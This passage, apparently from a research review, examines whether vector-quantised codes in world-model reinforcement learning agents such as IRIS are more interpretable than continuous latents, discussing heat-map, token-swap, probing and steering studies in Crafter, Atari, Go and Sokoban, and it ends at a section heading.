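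Discrete latents do not always improve performance. *Understanding the Effects of Discrete Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mitrea, 2024) found that a discrete world model did worse than a continuous one on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and was much harder to train.

Scannell and colleagues did not measure readability either, and their agent is only partly discrete when it chooses an action. It plans ahead with its world model, starting from a codebook entry for the current observation. For each later step, the planner averages the possible codes, weighted by their probabilities. If the codes −1 and 1 are equally likely, the planner continues from 0, even if the code for 0 stands for something unrelated. With other probabilities, the average may not match any entry in the codebook.

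## What do individual codes show when they are visualised?

Studies of performance do not show what a single code depicts. Eaton and colleagues examined this question using IRIS in Crafter, and found no earlier work on it for agents with world models. They left the agent's design unchanged, trained it until it stopped improving, and recorded 127,434 steps of play from 714 episodes. A Crafter frame shows the map around the player as a grid of square tiles, such as grass, water and stone, and uses icons and numbers to show the player's health and possessions. If codes work like words, some of IRIS's 512 codes should stand for these things.

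### One heat map per code

Eaton and colleagues made a Grad-CAM heat map for each code that IRIS used for a frame. They split the bright area into connected patches, dropped the smallest, and cropped a rectangle of the frame around each remaining patch. If a code represents water, all of its crops should show water.

They scored each pile with ResNet50, an image network trained to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection. ResNet50 turns each crop into a vector e of features. If code k has n crops with the average vector ē, its consistency score is

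$$C_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(e_i,\bar e)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a code that always marked the same kind of thing would score close to 1. As a baseline, Eaton and colleagues computed the same score for randomly drawn crops and averaged it over ten draws.

The researchers discarded the nine-tenths of the heat maps that contained only zeros. The remaining 205,231 maps covered 477 of the 512 codes, or about 430 maps per covered code. The recording would have produced about 2.04 million maps at 16 tokens per frame, so on average fewer than two tokens per frame had a usable map.

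Most of the 477 codes scored barely higher than the random crops, and only the few best stood out. The crops gave the same impression. Code 46 consistently marked the numbers in the inventory. Only a handful of other codes were nearly as consistent, marking stone, grass or water with some exceptions. For most codes, a random sample of crops was a jumble.

The heat maps for a given code tended to highlight the same part of the screen, especially for frequent codes. But we can infer little about content from location in Crafter, because the same spot in the map area of the screen can show grass at one moment and water the next as the player walks. The inventory stays in place, which may be why the inventory code was among the clearest.

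Eaton and colleagues also plotted the crop vectors of the ten highest-scoring codes with at least 500 crops each. Only a few of these codes had crops that formed a tight group of their own. Some had crops that formed several separate groups, like the uses of a word with several unrelated meanings.

Codes may carry meaning in pairs, so Eaton and colleagues looked for codes that often appeared together. They divided the number of joint appearances by the average number of times the two codes occurred. The highest rate was about 18 per cent, for codes 344 and 424. In both this pair and the next most frequent, 273 and 507, each code marked very consistent content when the two appeared together. But 344 and 424 appeared together in just one episode, where neighbouring frames look alike anyway, and each pair appeared in only about 0.1 per cent of frames. Eaton and colleagues doubt that all the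 readable codes and pairs together would explain even 10 per cent of what the agent sees, unless someone analysed every combination.

### Why the codes have no clear subject

Eaton and colleagues blame the encoder, which lets every token depend on the whole image, and the training, which never rewards the network for giving each object its own code.

Micheli and colleagues also trained IRIS with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a pre-trained image network extracts from the frame and its reconstruction. This loss favours reconstructions that look right, but it too measures only the finished picture.

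The size of the grid is a third reason. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses Craftax-classic, a near-replica of Crafter whose frames are nine-by-nine grids of tiles. If 16 tokens have to describe 81 tiles, each token has to cover about five, so a code for "water beside sand with a cow below" would use the available tokens better than a code for "water" alone.

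### How far to trust the test

The empty heat maps are the largest gap in the evidence. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a layer by its average gradient, adds the results, and in its standard form sets negative values to zero. An empty map therefore means that no region of the image counted in favour of the code. The code could be a default, chosen when no other code fits, or the method could be at fault. Grad-CAM presumably relied on the straight-through gradient, which skips the nearest-code step. The map may then show which parts of the image influenced the encoder's vector, but not why that vector was nearer to code 46 than to code 47.

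Eaton and colleagues do not explain the empty maps, and the two possible causes have different consequences. If the maps are empty because the codes were defaults, most of the agent's tokens are even less readable than the scores suggest. If Grad-CAM failed, the test missed most of the evidence and may have misjudged some codes. Either way, a label such as "inventory numbers" is based only on the occasions that produced a usable map, which were one in ten across the whole dataset.

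ResNet50 is also an odd choice for comparing these crops. It was trained on photographs, while a Crafter crop is a few pixels of a cartoon tile, so it may fail to separate tiles that a player would never confuse. It also cannot detect when a code stands for something outside the crop, such as "an enemy is approaching from the left". Its features are never negative, so even unrelated images have a cosine above zero, which narrows the range of scores.

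The formula can give a respectable score to a code with two unrelated meanings. Suppose half of a code's crops show water and half show stone, and ResNet50 gives the two kinds the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each crop has a cosine of 0.71 with it. The formula also favours rare codes. A code with only two crops scores 0.71 even if they are unrelated, because each crop makes up half of the average, while a code with 100 mutually unrelated crops would score 0.1. A fair baseline would therefore use as many random crops as the code has, but Eaton and colleagues compare every code with the same baseline value.

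Labels from the game could provide a better way to check what a code represents. Craftax-classic provides 145 ground-truth symbols with every frame, and Dedieu and colleagues trained a network to read these symbols from the image with 99 per cent accuracy. An experimenter could use such labels to count how often a code's bright region contains water. Tamkin and colleagues could measure the precision of their codes this way because they knew the true state at every step.

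These flaws make the exact number of readable codes uncertain, but they probably do not overturn the main finding, because the jumble is visible in the crops without ResNet50. One trained agent is enough to refute the claim that vector quantisation always produces readable codes, but not to show how common the failure is. A stronger agent might have had clearer codes, since IRIS earns only 25 per cent of the maximum reward in Crafter, compared with 65 per cent for human experts, according to figures that Dedieu and colleagues collected.

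The study also has no continuous agent for comparison. Eaton and colleagues could have trained the same autoencoder without the codebook, made heat maps for single numbers or directions in its latent, and scored those crops in the same way. Their result shows that most codes in this agent are hard to interpret, but not whether continuous latents are easier or harder.

### Swapping tokens in four Atari games

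A heat map of the input shows what led the encoder to choose a code. In the bachelor thesis *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu (2025) instead examined how the decoder turns the codes into a picture. The thesis is separate from the Pong study by Lu and colleagues. Lu trained IRIS on Breakout, Chopper Command, Demon Attack and Pong. The agents scored somewhat lower than the originals in Breakout and Pong and somewhat higher in the other two games. Lu then recorded 100 episodes of each game, along with the objects' true positions from the game's memory.

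The thesis tests whether IRIS always encodes a particular object at the same positions in its four-by-four grid of tokens. That would make the tokens somewhat readable even if no code has a fixed label, because a person looking for the ball would know which tokens to check.

Lu's first method compares pairs of frames that differ in only one object. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the paired frames have the same paddle position and bricks but different ball positions. Even in these pairs, the tokens differed at nearly all 16 positions. To find the changes that mattered, Lu grouped codes with similar vectors into clusters (37 for Breakout) and counted only changes between clusters. This assumes that codes with similar vectors have similar effects on the picture.

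In the second method, Lu trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict an object's position from the 16 tokens. Lu then shuffled the tokens at one of the 16 positions across the test frames and measured how much the prediction error grew. A large increase, called high permutation importance, means the forest relied on the token at that position. Lu did this once with all frames and once with only the matched frames from the first method.

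| Object | Positions with frequent cluster changes | Most important positions, all frames | Most important positions, matched frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Breakout | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Player in Chopper Command | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Player in Demon Attack | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Player's paddle in Pong | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| Opponent's paddle in Pong | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 | 8 |

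The two methods mostly select different positions. For the Breakout ball, clustering selects positions 12 to 15 and the random forest selects position 8. The methods also have no selected positions in common in Chopper Command or Demon Attack.

Pong is the partial exception. The tokens for a large object that stays in one column seem to remain roughly where the object is, even though the encoder can mix information from the whole picture. If the positions are numbered row by row from 0 to 15, then 3, 7, 11 and 15 form the right-hand column of the grid, and the player's paddle moves up and down the right side of the screen. The positions for the opponent's paddle all lie in the left half.

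Lu trusts the clustering method less, for good reasons. Lu chose the number of clusters by trial and error and picked the clustering algorithm by scoring its results by hand. Shrinking the frames to 64 by 64 pixels also turned the Breakout ball, originally two pixels by four, into a smudge whose shape and colour vary from frame to frame. Many token changes reflected the smudge's appearance rather than the ball's position.

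The random forest has problems too. Position 8 was also the most important position for predicting where the Breakout paddle was. A trained agent moves its paddle to meet the ball, so a token that records only the paddle would still help predict where the ball is. Permutation importance can also overlook positions that duplicate one another, because shuffling one copy leaves the other intact. Lu proposes training new predictors on only selected positions, which would show whether a small set is enough. Without that test, the thesis neither confirms nor rules out that each object has a fixed place in the code.

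### One token, two objects

Lu then examined single tokens by substitution. Take the 16 tokens z of a real frame, put code k at position i, let the decoder D draw both versions, and subtract one picture from the other:

$$\text{effect of } k \text{ at } i \;=\; \bigl|\,D(z \text{ with } z_i = k) - D(z)\,\bigr|$$

The difference image is black wherever the swap changed nothing. Lu did this in Breakout with token 191 at position 8, starting from three different frames. In the first, the swap moved the paddle, so it appears twice in the difference image, at its old and new positions. In the second, the same token changed both the paddle and the ball. In the third, the change to the ball appeared in a different place.

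So neither "paddle" nor "ball" is an adequate label for token 191 at this position. The changes were small and sharply bounded, so the token's effects were local, but they occurred in several places at once. Lu concludes that one token usually affects more than one object, and that moving one object usually takes several tokens.

Lu also concludes that a token's effect depends on the other tokens in the frame. The three pictures alone do not quite establish this, because the frames may have had different tokens at position 8 before the swap, and the difference image reflects both the token removed and the token added. A stricter test would keep the old token at position 8 the same across frames and vary only the other 15. Lu's interactive tool allows something close to this by changing one frame into another token by token, in any order, and Lu reports seeing the same dependence there.

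If that holds generally, neither a dictionary with one entry per code nor one with an entry for each code at each position will work for IRIS. But the substitutions are only a few examples from one game, and Lu did not count how often a token's effect changed with its surroundings.

### What the decoder draws by itself

Lu wanted to isolate the effect of one token by placing it in an empty frame. Vector quantisation has no "blank" code, so Lu assembled artificial frames from arbitrary codes instead. One used the first 16 codes that had occurred in the recorded Breakout games. Another used the first 16 codes in the codebook, four of which had never occurred. A third used only codes that had never occurred. The decoder turned all three into plausible pictures of Breakout.

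Sixteen codes that the agent never used cannot describe a Breakout screen. Lu suspects that the decoder supplies most of the picture and that the tokens only adjust it. This is plausible because every Breakout frame has the same walls, and every game starts with the same coloured rows of bricks. During training, the decoder can store these in its weights, so the 144 bits of tokens can encode what varies, such as the paddle, the ball and the missing bricks.

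This limits what we can learn by visualising codes. Decoded codes will look like scenes from the game whatever the codes mean, so a gallery of them needs a control row of unused codes. A code's label should also describe how the code changes the decoder's default picture. For example, the label "moves the paddle left from where it would have been" may be accurate when "paddle" is not.

The decoder also affects the agent's decisions, because the IRIS policy receives only the reconstructed image. If the decoder adds a brick because one was usually there in training, the policy can react to a brick that no token encoded. Even a complete reading of the tokens would then miss part of what the policy responds to.

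### Why a heat map only suggests an explanation

Even if a code passed every test so far and its heat map always highlighted the inventory, we still wouldn't know whether the code stood for the amount of wood, the presence of any digit, or the brightness of that corner. Researchers had already found this problem in heat maps of agents without codebooks.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found heat maps used as evidence for 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

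Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games whose state they could change directly. Most heat-map methods blur or mask pixels, which creates images the game could never produce, and the network's output on those images may mean little. Moving an object inside the game produces a valid frame. The agents were ordinary continuous networks.

The first explanation, that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, came from a Breakout heat map that was bright around a tunnel. Strong players clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind them. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the brightness depended on the location at least as much as on the tunnel. It faded when the tunnel moved left and grew when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

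The second concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its position on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it periodically, or replaced it with random numbers. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, so the display did affect its behaviour. Yet the heat map stayed almost the same in every case, so someone looking only at the map could not have told which changes hurt the agent and which did little harm.

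In the third case, also in Amidar, the impression that enemies grew brighter as they came closer to the player was wrong. Over 1,000 frames, there was no consistent relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state what is bright on the map, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. For code 46 in Crafter, the claim would be that the inventory numbers are bright, therefore the code represents how much wood the player has, and as a result the player collects wood when the number is low. Eaton and colleagues' heat maps provide evidence only about the first part. To test the second, an experimenter could change the amount of wood in the game and see whether another code replaces code 46. To test the third, the experimenter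 would have to change the code and watch what the player does.

Atrey and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and their maps explained actions, while those of Eaton and colleagues explained the choice of a code. But in both cases, a bright region is not enough to show that the network uses a particular concept. This limitation applies to both discrete and continuous agents, so a codebook does not make a heat map more conclusive.

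### Codes that are pictures

Some newer agents use codes that are already pictures, so each code can be viewed directly. Dedieu and colleagues cut each Craftax-classic frame into 81 tiles of seven by seven pixels and encode each tile separately. Their codebook is a list of tiles that the agent has seen. If a new tile is close enough to one on the list, it gets that tile's code. Otherwise, the agent adds it to the list as a new code. To draw a frame, the agent looks up the tile for each code and puts it in place.

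This removes both causes that Eaton and colleagues suspected, along with the decoder's influence on the image. Each token depends on only one tile, and the decoder has no weights, so it can't add learned patterns. Codes never change once they are on the list, whereas codes in IRIS drift throughout training. Dedieu and colleagues print the first 64 codes, and each is exactly the image that the agent will draw whenever it uses that code.

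At least in this game, these readable codes also helped the agent to play. In a series of otherwise similar agents, encoding tiles separately raised the reward from 43.4 to 58.9 per cent of the maximum, and replacing the learned codebook with the list of tiles raised it further to 65.0 per cent.

However, the codes reflect a tile's appearance rather than its meaning. Lighting and texture vary in Craftax-classic, so the same kind of tile can look different at different times and receive different codes. Dedieu and colleagues needed room for 4,096 codes, far more than the game has kinds of tile. A code may therefore always stand for the same kind of tile (consistency) without being the only code for it (uniqueness). The method also depends on the game being drawn on a regular grid. With tiles of nine by nine pixels, which straddle the true ones, the reward was 45.6 per cent, compared with 67.4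 per cent for the finished agent.

A world model can also make implausible forecasts even when each tile is readable. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in long imagined games, token-based models tend to duplicate objects, lose them, or turn them into other objects. A token can show a cow without recording which cow it is. Kim and colleagues added a step that either copies each token of the next frame from a particular place in the previous frame or generates it afresh. This raised the reward in Craftax-classic from 68.6 to 72.5 per cent with the same settings, and it also records where each tile came from. That record explains part of the forecast but not the agent's actions. In Dedieu and colleagues' agent, the policy still takes images as input, and they left a version that reads tokens to future work.

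*Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) uses a similar idea for robot arms. Each state code is a moment selected from recorded data, so a person can in principle look up the recording behind it. The model assigns a new state to the code that the robot's controller can reach in the fewest steps, so two states with the same code are close in terms of movement but may look quite different.

For image generators, *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025) searches for the combination of tokens that best represents a concept chosen by the user, instead of interpreting single codes. This fits what Lu saw in Breakout, but the user must name the concept first, so the method cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought of.

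### Codes with known effects and unknown subjects

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) presents nearly the reverse of the Crafter study. Pravetz trained agents to play Go on a 7×7 board, sorted each agent's internal features into 64 clusters, and then trained a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. Because the policy has no other input, the codes must affect its moves. When Pravetz replaced the cluster number with another, the chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials.

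The complete policy fits into a table of 64 rows, one for each cluster. The table shows how each code affects the moves, but not what the board positions in a row have in common. Pravetz leaves describing the clusters in words to future research.

The most common codes may not be the most useful ones to visualise. Pravetz replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular cluster came up. The share of games won fell by 9 percentage points for the most common cluster, which covered 33 per cent of positions, but by 48 points for another that covered 15 per cent. Eaton and colleagues chose their example codes by frequency, which avoids cherry-picking but may miss the codes that matter most to the agent. The exact drops need some caution because one of Pravetz's agents won 98 per cent of its games against the same opponent while staying in a single cluster, which means it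 did not respond to the board at all.

The clusters were only partly reproducible. When Pravetz repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the adjusted Rand index was 0.21, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones. A second measure, which penalises differences in positions near the edge of a cluster less, gave 0.59. A description of cluster 16 from one run might therefore not fit any cluster in the next.

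The same method failed in Breakout. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life, and the policy that saw only cluster numbers earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes the failure to the ball's motion. The clusters group frames that look alike, but two such frames can require opposite moves if the ball is travelling left in one and right in the other.

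## What can probes read from discrete and from continuous latents?

Someone who examines codes one at a time can miss information spread across several of them. For example, Lu could not tie the Breakout ball to fixed positions in the IRIS grid, but the 16 tokens together may still determine where the ball is. A probe can detect such information because it reads a whole internal state at once. Probes also work on any list of numbers, so an experimenter can use the same kind on agents with and without a codebook.

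Zhang did this with IRIS and DIAMOND. The study is the closest thing to a direct comparison of a discrete and a continuous agent.

### The same probes on two agents

Zhang recorded activations at every stage of both world models in Breakout and Pong, and trained two kinds of probe on each stage. The linear probe predicts a quantity, such as the ball's position, as a weighted sum of the activations, with a penalty on large weights. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can also detect information that a weighted sum can't express. Zhang trained each probe on four-fifths of the frames and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been the test set.

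The score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here y is the true value in a frame, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average true value over all frames. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. At 0.85, the typical error is still about 39 per cent of the standard deviation of the ball's position.

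The table gives the Breakout scores at each model's best stage, with three baselines.

| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
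| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

Neither IRIS nor DIAMOND is consistently easier to probe. The linear probe scored slightly higher on IRIS for the ball's horizontal position, but the nonlinear probe did not. In Pong, the linear probe scored slightly higher on DIAMOND for the ball (0.98, compared with 0.97 on IRIS). Zhang's error ranges describe variation between splits of the same frames, so they don't show how much retraining the agents would change the scores.

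IRIS and DIAMOND also generate frames in different ways, so even a large gap between them would have been hard to attribute to the codebook. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues, 2026) separates these factors with four world models, one for each combination of discrete or continuous predictions with patch-by-patch or whole-frame generation. In a game modelled on Pac-Man, the discrete models kept their forecasts within the rules for longer and with less training compute, mainly because they handled the randomly moving ghosts better. The study measured whether forecasts were valid but did not test whether the models' internal states could be read. Probing those four models would give the controlled comparison that IRIS and DIAMOND cannot.

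### Continuous activations inside a discrete agent

Most of the IRIS probes read continuous activations rather than tokens. The score of 0.85 comes from layer 5 of the transformer, where the state is a vector of real numbers, as it is in DIAMOND. The score of 0.83 comes from the encoder that feeds the codebook, and the encoder also outputs real numbers. Zhang therefore compared continuous activations from both models, although only IRIS uses tokens.

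The transformer receives only tokens and actions, and a probe on its layer 0 already scores 0.84, so the tokens seem to preserve most of what the encoder extracted about the ball. However, the tokens could jointly determine the ball's position even if no single code had a stable meaning. Lu's random forests test the tokens more directly because they take the token indices as input.

As with Lu's forests, some of the information about the ball may be information about the paddle, which follows the ball. That would help explain why both agents scored much higher for the ball's horizontal position than for its height, since the paddle reveals little about height. A probe given only the paddle's true position would show how much this shortcut contributes.

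The agents differed more in where in the network probes could read the information. In IRIS, the linear score for the ball's horizontal position barely changed from one transformer layer to the next. Zhang suggests that the tokeniser handles where things are and the transformer handles how they change. In DIAMOND, the score was as low as −1.45 in the early stages, reached 0.81 in the narrow middle layer, and fell again as the network widened. At one later stage, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the nonlinear probe 0.91. In Pong, the linear probe scored 0.95 at the same stage.

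A linear probe at the wrong stage of DIAMOND would therefore suggest that the model did not encode the ball's position. The choice of stage matters less in IRIS, but probably because IRIS uses a transformer and DIAMOND a U-Net, rather than because IRIS's codes are discrete. DIAMOND's skip connections carry fine detail around the middle layer, so Zhang suspects that only that layer has to encode the scene abstractly.

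### Baselines that are too easy to beat

Probes can read the paddle's position and the score from raw pixels as well as from either world model's latents. Only the ball results could show that a model computed something, because the pixel baseline failed on the ball.

The probe on raw pixels, however, did worse than one that always predicts the average, which is suspicious. On a black screen with one bright ball, a weighted sum of the pixels can give the ball's horizontal position if each pixel's weight is its column number. Bricks and a blurred ball make this harder in Breakout, but a competent probe should still do at least as well as predicting the average. The likely cause of the failure is overfitting. Each frame contains 12,288 numbers, and each probe learned from 8,000 frames. With more weights than examples, a regression can match its training frames by relying on coincidences, such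 as which bricks were missing when the ball was on the left.

The other baselines support the same conclusion. With shuffled labels there is nothing to learn, so a well-regularized probe would predict the average and score about 0, but Zhang's scored about −0.5. An untrained network usually preserves much of its input, yet here it scored −1.14 for the paddle, which can be read almost perfectly from the pixels.

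The ball scores for IRIS and DIAMOND may therefore show only that the trained models encode the scene in a form that suits this particular regression. This is a weaker claim than that the position is not easy to read from the pixels. A fairer test would adjust the penalty on large weights separately for each representation, or first compress the pixels to as many numbers as the layer they are compared with. The nonlinear scores of 0.91 have no separate baseline, because Zhang gives only one figure for each baseline.

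### Pushing the state along a probe's direction

Zhang also pushed hidden states along the linear probes' directions to test whether IRIS uses the information the probes read. Zhang reports this test only for layer 5 of IRIS in Breakout and not for DIAMOND, so the causal part of the study doesn't compare the two agents.

Larger pushes changed the predictions more. The correlation between push size and KL divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its height and the paddle's position. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

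Almost any direction would have produced this pattern. The KL divergence is zero when there is no push, and it is never negative. A smooth curve with its minimum at zero starts out flat and then rises roughly with the square of the push:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\hat w^{\top}F\,\hat w$$

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in each direction of the hidden state. The divergence grows with the size of the push, α, unless moving along ŵ has no effect on the predictions. For evenly spaced pushes from zero up to some maximum, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97. A random direction that followed this formula would give the same correlation as the ball direction. Zhang reports no pushes along random directions.

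The size of the effect is more informative. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. For comparison, changing a 50:50 choice to 53:47 gives a divergence of about 0.002, and changing it to 63:37 gives about 0.035. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but the same α can represent different on-screen distances for the ball and the paddle. If a probe predicts position as w·h + b, a push of α along the unit vector ŵ = w/‖w‖ raises the predicted position by α‖w‖, so the two pushes represent the same distance only if the two probes' weight vectors have the same length.

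None of these numbers measures what changed in the forecast. Testing for the predicted effect would also require IRIS to generate the altered frame, so that the experimenter could check that the ball had moved the implied distance and nothing else had moved.

The token ablations have a similar limit. Replacing tokens with zeros, averages or random codes gave nearly the same ranking of the 16 positions by importance, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. Replacing token 0, which covers part of the score and the bricks, had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. But token 0 is also the first token of every frame that the transformer reads, which might give it unusual influence whatever it depicts.

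According to the paper's abstract, tokens that contain objects are disproportionately important. The results for the ball are hard to reconcile with this. Zhang reports positive correlations between a token's importance and its distance from the ball, about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong. Taken literally, this would mean that tokens further from the ball mattered more, although Zhang may have meant closeness.

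Zhang also found that, averaged over many frames, IRIS's attention heads focus on different regions of the screen. Such averages can show that a head focuses on one corner, but not that it tracks a moving ball.

### Facts that a model contains but mishandles

A world model can predict badly even when probes read its latent state perfectly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this in CartPole, a task in which an agent moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it. They used the true simulator as the world model, so its latent was the exact physical state, and then added noise to the step that computes the next state. Linear and nonlinear probes still had an R² of 1, but the forecasts and the reward got worse.

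In a variant, they scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function. The linear probe then scored poorly even before they added noise, when the model still predicted perfectly. So neither a high nor a low linear score is enough to establish whether a model is sound.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose a different measure, latent rollout consistency. The model starts from one state, receives the recorded actions, and predicts its own latent H steps ahead. They compare this prediction with the latent that the encoder produces from the actual observations. They applied the measure to DreamerV3, whose latent is partly discrete, and to two continuous models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks. None of the models solved the tasks by predicting the environment faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions diverged from the actual outcomes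 within a few steps.

To test what made up for TD-MPC2's poor forecasts, researchers removed the parts that predict reward, predict value and propose actions, then planned with the frozen latent dynamics model alone. Reward dropped sharply for the versions that had learned CartPole and Pendulum from images, so the removed parts had been compensating for an inaccurate dynamics model.

Models trained on images had particular trouble with velocity, which Zhang did not probe in IRIS or DIAMOND. Zhang acknowledges that probes on single frames may miss what the transformer encodes about change over time.

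LeWM shows the same gap in another task, moving an agent between two rooms. The original LeWM study reported a correlation of about 0.996 between the agent's true position and a linear probe's estimate. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of that study, confirms that the latent encodes position almost linearly. Yet in the original study, LeWM planned worse than another model that it had matched or beaten on the probes.

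### A codebook used as a probe

At the later DIAMOND stage where the linear probe scored −0.27 and the nonlinear probe 0.91, the nonlinear probe may have computed the position itself rather than read it from the activations. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, calls this the attribution problem. A strong enough probe can succeed on activations with little useful structure, because the probe supplies the structure. For instance, a language model attached to a video model might describe a scene fluently from its general knowledge of language. One known safeguard is to measure how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels. Liu proposes a probe that receives no labels.

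Liu studied V-JEPA 2, a video model with continuous latents that learns by predicting the latents of hidden parts of a clip instead of their pixels. Liu froze the model so that it could not adapt to the probe, then passed 48 short clips of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jump and marching through it. Each clip became 1,568 vectors of 1,024 numbers. A small quantiser compressed each vector to 256 numbers and replaced the result with the nearest of eight codes. The quantiser never received the names of the activities, so Liu argues that any difference in codes between activities must come from the video model.

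The differences were slight. Code 5 was the most common for every activity, covering nearly all the archery clips, about 90 per cent of the bowling clips and about 70 per cent of the marching clips. A clip's code provided 0.036 bits of information about whether it showed archery or bowling, and 0.117 bits about whether it showed archery or marching. Telling two equally common activities apart takes 1 bit, so the codes provided roughly 4 and 12 per cent of the information needed. Liu instead compares these figures with 3 bits, the maximum for eight codes.

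Liu reports that all the differences are highly significant, but concedes that the tests treat the 1,568 vectors in a clip as independent, although they come from the same scene. With about ten clips per activity, archery and bowling differ by only one clip. Marching differs more from archery, with three clips in ten on other codes compared with none for archery, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

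The argument about attribution is also only partly convincing. Withholding labels does prevent the probe from learning the answer, but quantisation adds its own structure because, as Liu acknowledges, it draws boundaries whether or not the latents fall into natural groups. The compression step alone has about 262,000 trainable weights, while a linear probe on the same vectors needs 1,025 for each quantity it predicts. The settings also mattered, since the vectors collapsed onto a few codes in two of the three configurations Liu tried. The codebook turned a continuous latent into a short list of symbols, but the results don't show what code 5 stands for.

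### Steering the plans of a continuous agent

The best causal evidence from any probing study discussed here comes from an agent with no codebook. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no world model. Its policy has a recurrent state with three layers, each containing 32 real numbers for every square of the grid.

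Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans would represent, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both are about the future, so the researchers could only label the squares after watching the whole episode.

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe receives only the 32 numbers for the square in question and has 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. It did far better than a probe that received the observation instead. Adding the surrounding squares helped very little, which suggests that the agent stores the plan for each square at that square. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate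 as the agent kept computing.

Bush and colleagues then used the probe's weights to change the agent's plans. The probe scores class k by the weighted sum w_k·g, where g is the 32 numbers for a square. Adding w_k to g raises that score by ‖w_k‖², which makes the square look more like a member of class k. They built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

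As a control, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar length. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across five sets of vectors. The change concerned the agent's path in one kind of level and a box's path in the other.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
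| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control was necessary because random vectors sent the agent the long way round in roughly 30 per cent of attempts. Their success also varied widely from one set to the next, so a researcher who tested a single random vector might have mistaken a lucky result for a real effect. The probe vectors still did much better in every row, although the margin for box paths in layer 1 was only about 25 percentage points.

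In this experiment, the researchers correctly predicted the content of the change as well as its size, and they measured the change in the agent's moves. Zhang's pushes didn't test the content of the change or its effect on the agent's moves. The researchers also probed the policy itself, whereas Zhang probed the world models in IRIS and DIAMOND, which don't choose the moves in the real game.

The exact label is still in doubt, because a vector that represented "this square is blocked" would cause the same detour as one that represented "the agent will never step here". The researchers also had to think of the two concepts before they could probe for them. The task suited the method, since the agent observes a symbolic grid instead of an image and its recurrent state has the same layout as the board.

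### Plans in single channels

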